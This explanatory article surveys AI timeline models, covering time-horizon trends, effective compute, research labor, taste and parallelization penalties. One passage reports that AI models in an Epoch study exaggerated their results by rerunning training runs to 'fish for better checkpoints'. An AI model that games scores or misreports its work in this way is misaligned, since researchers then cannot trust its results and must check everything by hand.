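# Research labor, experiment compute and diminishing returns in AI timeline models

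## Why a time-horizon forecast needs a model of research

AI timeline models are quantitative forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of an AI company's programming. Forecasters have based them on surveys of experts, the growth of AI companies' revenue and comparisons between computers and the human brain. Since 2025, several of the best-known models have started from measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls this length the time horizon and has tracked its growth in systems released since 2019. The simplest forecast extends that growth at its past rate. Anyone who doubts that the rate will hold needs to explain what produces AI progress, and a large part of that explanation is how much research AI companies do and how much improvement they get from it.

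### The plain extrapolation

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. This is the time a human would need, and the model may need much less. Horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long.

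From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, slightly more than tripling each year. Growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, and reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given only about six hours by then.

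A forecaster might decide that a milestone requires a 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the recent pace and 43 months at the old one. The milestone would then arrive in autumn 2028 or mid-2030. If it requires 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is still a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in 2025, the dates move to mid-2029 and late 2031.

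The required horizon is itself a guess. The most important milestone here is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for this milestone from three years to one because a single new model had impressed him.

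Errors in measuring today's horizon have a limited effect on forecasts. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Systematic errors in those times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

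Two other criticisms are more serious because they concern the slope of the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons inferred from benchmark scores with horizons on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap of 33 times would delay a forecast by about a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would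 make the delay grow over time.

### Why the line may bend

A time-horizon trend, however well measured, describes only the conditions that produced it, and one of those was rapid growth in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, plotted OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025 beside the horizons of its models. On a logarithmic scale, both were roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope. This is weak evidence that compute caused the longer horizons, because AI companies were also hiring quickly in those years and almost any two exponential trends will correlate. It is still a reason for caution, because OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If horizons follow compute, models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029.

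In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect slower growth in both training compute and human labor. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that time-horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, was taking up a growing share of compute, and that share cannot grow forever. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet.

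AI assistance pushes the other way, because progress should speed up as AI systems get better at helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even so, it overturned the expectations of at least one group of forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up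 that large by November below 4%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that the line must curve upward whatever happens to the inputs. It reasons that an AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the trend should eventually go to infinity. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle how strong this effect is. He points out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that the parameter for this effect could by itself move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

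A trend line fitted to calendar dates cannot account for a cut in a chip budget or an AI system that triples a research team's output. Timeline modelers therefore replace the date with a different quantity.

### Effective compute

That quantity is effective compute, the product of training compute and software efficiency, S. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. Software efficiency is the factor by which better methods have reduced the training compute needed for a given capability since a reference date.

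Suppose a company trains its best model this year with 10^26 operations, and S is set to 1 for this year's methods. Kwa assumes that compute currently grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of 5. A year later, the company uses 2.6 × 10^26 operations, and with better methods each one achieves as much as five did before. The new model is as capable as one trained with 1.3 × 10^27 operations using the old methods. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 13, with software contributing more than the added operations.

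Experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on testing ideas, does not appear in that product. Researchers might, for example, train many small models to see whether a change in method helps. None of these operations goes into the final model, but researchers need them to find the factor of five. For convenience, Kwa uses a single compute series for experiments and for training the final model, while Whitfill and colleagues assume that each keeps a constant share of the total.

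Multiplying software by compute assumes that a better method gives the same proportional gain at every scale, which may not be true. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that much algorithmic progress may depend on methods that help only in large training runs. In that case, software would improve much more slowly if training runs stopped growing.

To forecast time horizons, a model needs a link from effective compute to task length. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of that link on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but share the same methods. The logarithm of the horizon, which they mostly inferred from other benchmarks, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences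 between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not treat this as decisive because there were only two families and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

### The law of motion

Training compute can enter a forecast as a projection of spending and chip supply. Software efficiency needs an explanation, and nearly all the models here use the same one:

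dS/dt = R · S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which software efficiency rises. R is research effort, which combines labor, experiment compute and, in some models, skill at choosing experiments. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly further proportional gains get harder as efficiency rises.

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in a 1995 model of economic growth to describe how researchers add to an economy's stock of ideas. Some papers use notation closer to his, with φ in place of 1 − β.

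Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, R / S^β. If β is above zero and research effort is fixed, this rate falls as S rises. To keep the rate steady, a company must increase its research effort in proportion to S^β. In this model, past growth was steady because AI companies added researchers and chips at a steady rate. If research effort started to grow half as fast, the growth rate of software efficiency would eventually halve too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months while inputs grow as quickly as they do now.

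Unlike an ordinary growth forecast, these models make research effort (R) depend partly on software efficiency (S). Labor and experiment compute combine to produce research effort, which raises software efficiency. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives capability, and more capable AI systems do more of the research, which adds to labor and so to research effort. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how strongly each step affects the next. A jump in capability may add little useful labor, extra labor may be held up by slow experiments, or the remaining ideas may be harder to find.

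Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through the loop from METR's finding at Anthropic. If capability advances twice as fast while training compute grows at its old pace, software has to make up the whole difference. With Kwa's growth rates, effective compute would have to rise 169-fold in a year instead of 13-fold, and software efficiency 65-fold instead of 5-fold, which is 2.6 times the old exponential growth rate. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 for this speed-up. She then assumes labor and experiment compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. Labor would then have to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or 4- to 9-fold.

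The answer depends heavily on the exponent assumed for labor. If the exponent is one quarter instead of one half, which is within the range Kwa considers plausible, the same observation requires 16 to 81 times as much labor. METR's measurement alone is not enough to determine which figure is right, and the two imply very different levels of capability for the AI systems Anthropic already has.

### Four models

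The law of motion was in use before anyone measured time horizons. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, both had a research equation of this kind, but they estimated the compute needed for advanced AI by comparison with the human brain. Four later models differ mainly in what they include in R.

The AI 2027 timelines model appeared in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid takeoff to superintelligence. The model extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder" and adjusted its pace for help from AI. Labor was the only input in the model's research equation.

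Whitfill and colleagues, by contrast, included only experiment compute in their November 2025 model. Additional AI labor therefore has no effect on progress in the model, so software cannot improve itself in a runaway loop, and time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. They adopted this assumption partly because it is simple, and say that the model holds only while compute is the bottleneck.

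The AI Futures Model replaced the AI 2027 model in December 2025, and its makers revised it several times in 2026. It includes labor and experiment compute, and treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The original version used METR's trend to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives to METR's trend, AI companies' revenue and the speed-up AI gives programmers, and preferred the speed-up.

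Kwa published his model in February 2026 as a simpler check on that one. It has 8 parameters, compared with the 33 he counted in the earlier model. It combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function and leaves out research taste. In place of time horizons, it uses the share of research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do the remaining tasks.

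## What counts as research labor

"Labor" in these models can mean the number of researchers, the amount of coding done by people and AI systems, or skill in choosing what to try next. These can change independently. For example, a company can double its coding output without hiring anyone, and a better head of research can improve its choice of experiments without more coding. AI also contributes unequally to the three, so a forecast depends on which one L, the labor variable, measures.

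Of the models that include labor, Kwa's simpler one for METR starts from headcount. In it, human labor doubles every year until 2029 and grows by 10% a year afterwards, and AI multiplies what those people get done. The AI 2027 model combined the number, speed and skill of coders into one milestone, the "superhuman coder". *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes this as matching the productivity of a company whose coders are all as good as its best one, work 30 times faster and exist in 30 copies each. The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste separately.

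### Headcount

Total headcount is easy to find, but it includes sales, policy and product staff as well as researchers. Suppose an AI company grows from 1,000 people to 4,000 while the share doing research falls from a half to a quarter. Its headcount quadruples, but its research staff only doubles. Using headcount in the law of motion would therefore overstate how much extra research effort the company needed to keep its software improving, and how quickly progress gets harder.

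AI makes the narrower counts less reliable too. Anthropic reports code output per "active contributor", meaning anyone who has written code for the company in the past twelve months. Kwa points out that salespeople who start coding would join that group and lower its average if they wrote less than the average engineer. Headcount also treats all researchers as equal. In the AI Futures Model, one of the very best researchers gets nearly four times as much out of an experiment as a typical colleague. If a company lost its ten best researchers, its headcount would barely change, but it could lose far more progress than if ten typical researchers had left.

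### Coding labor, task by task

The AI Futures Model treats coding as a continuous range of tasks, from those that AI could do early to those it will do last. Nobody has measured how far along that range AI has come. Epoch AI, in a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research, notes that forecasters have had to rely on proxies such as effective compute and time horizons. Modelers therefore assume a curve. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa uses the same curve for AI research as a whole, and it can be written like this:

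f = 1 / (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is effective compute, H is the level of E at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as E grows. Kwa's range for v implies that effective compute must grow by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%. At the 13-fold annual growth he assumes, a company that starts the year at 50% would finish it at 85% in the fast case and 65% in the slow one.

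Kwa's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model's curve has a default ceiling of 105%, so it crosses 100% at some finite level of effective compute, after which AI can do all coding. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The modelers set the ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave people better than AI at some important coding tasks forever, which they consider unrealistic. Their working definition of the Automated Coder follows from this picture. It is an AI that, running on 5% of a present-day company's compute, would code as productively on its own as the company's human coders would without AI.

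A fixed share of the company's compute runs AI coders, and the model allocates that compute and the human coders across tasks to maximize output. On any single task, human and AI work are added together. AI productivity on a task starts at an initial level when the task first becomes automatable, then rises as a power of effective compute. Human coders gradually move to the tasks that AI cannot do yet.

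The last step combines the tasks with a CES function in which ρ = −2, so the elasticity of substitution is one third. If G is the amount of work going into each task, total coding labor is the average of G^(−2) across all tasks, raised to the power −1/2. Low values of G dominate that average, so a company that writes code quickly but tests it slowly gets only a small benefit from the extra code.

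Kwa leaves out even that small benefit. He assumes that tasks cannot substitute for one another at all and that AI always finishes its share before people finish theirs. The speed-up is then 1/(1−f), a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law.

The two assumptions give quite different answers. Suppose AI can do half of all coding tasks and the company can run as many AI coders as it likes. All the human coders move to the remaining half, so each of those tasks gets twice as many people as before. Under Kwa's rule, that is the whole gain: 2x. With ρ = −2, the automated tasks have so much labor that they drop out of the average, leaving

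((1−f) · (1/(1−f))^(−2))^(−1/2) = (1−f)^(−1.5)

which is 2.8x at f = 0.5. The additional gain over 2x comes from having more AI work than the human coders can match. If AI only kept pace with them, putting two units of work into each automated task, the CES function would also give exactly 2x. With ten units per automated task it gives 2.77x, so the company does not need anything close to unlimited AI labor to get most of the benefit.

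The gap widens as automation spreads. At f = 0.9, Kwa's rule gives a speed-up of 10x and the CES function gives 32x. The choice also affects how modelers interpret the speed-ups companies observe today. If a company observes a 2x speed-up, Kwa's rule implies that it has automated half its tasks, while the CES function with ρ = −2 and abundant AI labor implies 37%.

Under the logistic curve and Kwa's rule together, the speed-up minus one equals (E/H)^v, which grows exponentially if effective compute grows at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project now extrapolates the same quantity, coding uplift minus one, to forecast the Automated Coder from uplift. Under Kwa's assumptions, this quantity would double every 5 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the summer of 2026 was 5 months.

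The AI Futures Model raises coding labor to a power of about one half before combining it with experiment compute, because many workers in parallel accomplish less than fewer, faster workers who supply the same total labor.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Model combines coding labor and experiment compute into experiment throughput, then multiplies throughput by research taste to get research effort. Because compute for experiments is limited, each further doubling of coding labor raises throughput by less. Doubling taste makes each experiment worth twice as much, so it doubles research effort however scarce compute is. The modelers therefore expect taste to drive most of the acceleration once AI can do all the coding.

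The model measures taste on a scale based on differences between people. The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation of skill multiplies it by about 1.5. By mid-2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had both set the ratio of top to median taste at 4, and Halstead had set it at 4.35. AI moves up the same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows by a given factor.

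The evidence for this scale is thin. The AI Futures Project surveyed 12 people and compared how much taste rises per standard deviation near the top of the profession with how much it rises from the middle to the top. The ratio was close to one, as a lognormal distribution requires. It was 1.01 assuming respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 assuming a population of 100. Even if 12 answers were enough to establish the pattern among people, they could not show that it continues beyond the best person. On this scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste. Kwa has said he has no idea whether such a researcher would really find ideas 50 times better. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect near the human range.

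The model calculates the company's average research taste after AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse. The average rises slowly at first. With the 3.7x gap, an AI with the taste of the median researcher raises it by about 12%, because the AI replaces only the weaker half, many of whom are only slightly worse. An AI at the 90th percentile raises the average by about 60%, and one that matches the best researcher in a thousand multiplies it by 3.4.

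Kwa objects to averaging taste across researchers, because it means the best researcher in a thousand contributes only about a third of one percent of the company's taste, although that person may be setting the direction for hundreds of others. The modelers have accepted much of this. They planned to replace the average with another rule but ran out of time, and a more faithful version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls. Their model also ignores the possibility that human and AI judgment work better together than either does alone. If top researchers do steer everyone else, AI with ordinary taste is worth even less than the model implies, and AI that surpasses the top researchers is worth more. Progress would then be slower early on and speed up more sharply later.

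Kwa's own model omits taste because he sees its early stages as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and he ignores the later stages. He therefore uses the model to forecast when AI will automate research, but not how fast progress would go after that.

### How good AI judgment is

Until recently, estimates of AI's research taste were guesses. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, provides the most direct measurement so far. It uses eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under evaluation proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes all the code. The 24 human experts who attempted the same tasks used the same coding agent. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end chip. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the AI needs 20, the AI has a multiplier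 of 2.

The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores from the same experiment, ignoring how much compute each attempt had used. On that measure, models improved by a factor of two every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The multiplier measures how quickly an AI reaches the expert's best score, but not how far it exceeds that score. So it seems that recent models have become much faster at reaching good solutions, while the quality of their final solutions has risen at the old rate. Which trend is more relevant to an AI company depends on whether its problem is the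 cost of experiments or a shortage of better ideas.

The experiment provides little evidence about how well either models or people produce new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature, nor did any human submission. Models were worse than experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest human participants measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, to match the conditions of most real research, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

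Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026. This raised the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In a taste-only singularity, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. They call the result a naive extrapolation. It requires the three-month trend to continue, to hold inside AI companies, and to apply to parts of taste they did not measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving.

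Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, while the AI Futures Model treats it as a multiplier on total experiment throughput. The two are nearly equivalent when one chip runs one experiment at a time, but they can differ in a company with many thousands of chips. If doubling the compute there produces less than twice the throughput, an AI whose taste is "worth twice the compute" counts as less than a doubling of taste in the model.

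*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that problem selection is keeping up. It compares AI research proposals in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Political economy is very different from machine learning, and one scholar's work is a narrow standard. Still, the models fell short at choosing questions, which TasteVal doesn't measure.

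In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the whole research process at once. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each to develop a new way of refining a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent technique that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that technique's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of it. A lack of ideas was only part of the problem, because newer models that already knew the technique did better but still fell short of the original result.

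Both models also exaggerated. They reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand. If an AI's work needs this much checking, the time researchers spend on it offsets part of the labor the AI adds.

These results contradict TasteVal less than they may seem to, because Owen and Bye tested a single innovation with slightly older models and asked for something new, while Jaffe and Sherburn rewarded any improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar pattern when it had several models run research projects autonomously. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. AI now seems to be good at choosing experiments within a known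 approach, but there is little sign so far that it can find a new one.

Companies describe their own AI more favorably. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research. Kwa's objection to the averaging rule also applies here. If that share includes the decisions about which research programs to pursue, people could still supply most of the judgment that matters.

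### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Most estimates of how much AI adds to research labor today come from self-reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The speedup can exceed the gain in value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but would probably never have built it without AI. Kwa reports an average answer of around 2x. At Anthropic, the median employee reported 4x in March.

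People are not good at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. When METR later tried to run similar experiments, too many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

In July 2026, Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code merged at Anthropic. The company had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did nothing for the other half. With a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times the code and an unchanged amount of everything else gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the output. This is serial uplift, as if every researcher worked 2.83 times faster.

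One would expect the answer to depend on how well code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If the two are strong complements, a flood of code should be nearly useless. Kwa found that it hardly matters, provided that researchers divide their time sensibly:

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
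|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When code and other work are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on other work. Producing eight times the code in so little time requires an extremely large speed-up per hour. When the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour can explain the eightfold increase. The two effects nearly cancel. Kwa also uses the table to argue that σ is at least 0.5, since he doubts that coding is more than 23 times faster or that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it.

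The cancellation is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the result is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the factor by which code output increased. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. If output per contributor rose to 30 times the old level, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5x for σ = 0.5, 5.5x for σ = 1 and 8.5x for σ = 2. The method worked unusually well in mid-2026 and will get less precise if code output keeps rising.

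The assumed share of time spent coding makes a much bigger difference. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. At 30%, uplift would be 1.9x, and at 70% it would be 4.3x.

Line counts can also overstate how much more work gets done, because code written with AI tends to be longer. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. Kwa applied this correction to a version of his model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Without the correction, that version gives 2.3x to 2.7x.

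Other code works but barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks these problems could be enough to defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which under the Cobb-Douglas assumption means an uplift of only 1.6x.

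Kwa's best reply is that wordiness cannot explain most of the rise in Anthropic's code output per person after 2025. Output was 2.5 times the old level at the end of that year, when AI was already writing most of the code, then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, though the newer models were not noticeably wordier. This reply does not address low-value code, which could easily have multiplied over the same months. However, Kwa's assumption that AI gives no help outside coding is surely too pessimistic, and even a 1.3x speed-up there would raise the uplift from 2.83x to 3.2x. His central estimate of 2.5x seems reasonable, but an uplift below 2x is more plausible than he suggests, because the wordiness correction alone is nearly enough to bring it that low.

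Faster researchers still have to wait for compute, so a 2.83x uplift in research labor speeds up overall progress by less than that. The uplift is therefore compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, which, as Kwa quotes it, put the effect of AI on the company's overall progress "well short of" a sustained doubling. Kwa converts labor uplift to overall speed-up with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who argues that the overall speed-up could be roughly the speed-up in labor to the power 0.55, times the increase in compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, the formula gives an overall speed-up of about 1.77x (2.83^0.55), and doubling the pace of progress would take a labor uplift of about 3.5x.

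Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 is a judgment about how research works, and Kwa does not present it as a measurement. It applies to making researchers faster, whereas the labor exponent in Kwa's February model, which is never much above a third, applies to adding researchers. The two can therefore differ without conflicting. The AI Futures Model assumes that doubling the workforce is worth only about as much as making everyone 1.4 times faster. Under that assumption, Greenblatt's exponent becomes about 0.28 for additional workers, which is well inside Kwa's range.

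## The penalty for working in parallel

The figure of 1.4 comes from the parallel exponent, λ. In a model that uses it, L people working in parallel do L^λ units of useful work. At λ = 1, work grows in proportion to the number of people, and at λ = 0, extra people add nothing. The AI Futures Model sets λ at about 0.5, so doubling the number of coders multiplies the work done by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Four times as many coders do twice the work, and a hundred times as many do ten times the work. If the same coders each worked a hundred times faster instead, they would do a hundred times the work, because the team would be no larger.

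This one number covers several kinds of loss. Researchers who don't know each other's plans may try the same idea. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) explains why such duplication is more wasteful in research than in manufacturing. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but a second copy of the same blueprint is almost worthless. A larger team also spends more time dividing up the work, reading each other's results and fitting the pieces together. And some steps have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are available.

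*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates this waiting in swarms, which are groups of AI agents working on one project at the same time. A project in the simulation is a network of steps, and no step can begin until the steps it builds on are complete. A typical network has 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step in the deepest layer takes ten times as long as one in the first layer. A single agent would need roughly 3,000 units of time for the whole project, while the longest chain of dependent steps takes 94, so even an unlimited swarm could work only a little over 30 times as fast as one agent. A power law has no such limit. At λ = 0.5, a thousand agents work 32 times as fast as one, and ten thousand work 100 times as fast.

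Chai fitted the shape of these networks to two real searches, one for a better way to pretrain language models and one for a better image generator. The best recipe in each search lay 94% and 92% of the way down its network, respectively, so most of the waiting came before it was found. Shorter routes to the same recipes may have existed, which would make the real limit higher.

People are another source of delay as long as they still make some of the decisions. Liang (2026) models a task as a series of small decisions, a fraction of which are too novel for the AI agent and need human judgment. In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per task, but that effort still grows in proportion to the task's size. The best size for a human team also shrinks as its agents improve.

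### Where the values come from

The exponent comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones called the loss "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how quickly technology would advance with a fast-growing population of AI researchers, uses λ = 3/4. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers do about 32 times the useful work, compared with 10 times at λ = 0.5.

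Long-run growth data cannot show which value of λ is right. Suppose the law of motion has R^λ in place of R, and research effort R grows at a steady rate g. Software efficiency S can then grow steadily only if S^β, where β is the difficulty exponent, rises as fast as R^λ, so S grows at the rate (λ/β)·g. The data therefore determine the ratio of λ to β, but neither one separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* pairs λ = 3/4 with β = 2.4 for technology in general, but λ = 1 with β = 3.2 would predict the same long-run growth.

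If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first speed up 32-fold with the first pair and 100-fold with the second. Human research has rarely, if ever, grown that abruptly, so modelers have had to choose λ largely by judgment. The AI Futures Model's value of 0.5 is one such judgment.

### Parallel and serial uplift

Even people who build these models can misread each other's uplift figures. In a discussion of his simpler model, Kwa used an uplift of 1.6x for the start of 2026, taken from the AI Futures Project's website. Lifland said it should have been 1.8x, because the website didn't reflect a late change to a parameter. He added that this was a parallel uplift, meaning that having the AI systems was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers, along with the staff needed to coordinate them. The serial uplift in Lifland's model is the square root of that, or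 1.34x.

Correcting the parallel uplift from 1.6x to 1.8x raised the serial uplift only from 1.26x to 1.34x. Mistaking 1.8x for a serial uplift would be a much larger error, because it would imply a parallel uplift of 3.24x.

Kwa replied that his model also starts from parallel uplift but raises it to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The same 1.8x then becomes only 1.06x to 1.19x. His exponent is lower partly because it also reflects how much labor matters compared with compute, which the AI Futures Model handles in a separate step.

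Confusing parallel uplift with serial uplift can move a forecast by more than a year. Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone when parallel uplift reaches 100x, which at λ = 0.5 is the same as a serial uplift of 10x. The forecaster extrapolates uplift minus one, as the AI Futures Project does, with a doubling time of five months. Going from a parallel uplift of 1.8x to 100x takes seven doublings, or 35 months. If the forecaster starts from the same 1.8x but uses the serial target of 10x, the milestone appears to be 17 months away.

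Estimates based on code output need the same conversion. At λ = 0.5, a company without AI would need eight times as many researchers to match the 2.83x serial uplift that METR (2026) derived from Anthropic's code.

AI systems can be both faster and more numerous than people, so it is harder to say which kind of uplift an AI workforce provides. The "superhuman coder" of the AI 2027 model had 30 copies for each human coder, and each copy worked 30 times faster than a human. If λ = 0.5 applies to all 900 (30 × 30) units of labor, they are worth a 30x serial uplift. If it applies only to the number of copies, they are worth 30 × 30^0.5, or 164x. The AI Futures Model adds AI and human labor before applying the exponent, so it counts a gain in speed the same as an equal gain in the number of copies.

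*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* gives a reason to think this is too pessimistic. It compares imaginary companies with the same total compute but different numbers of researchers and different amounts of time. Anyone who thinks a company with far less time and fewer researchers would make much less progress should also expect a large, very fast AI workforce to make much more. The argument works only to the extent that thinking time limits researchers, because an AI that thinks 30 times faster still has to wait for its training runs.

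### Labor alone or all research effort

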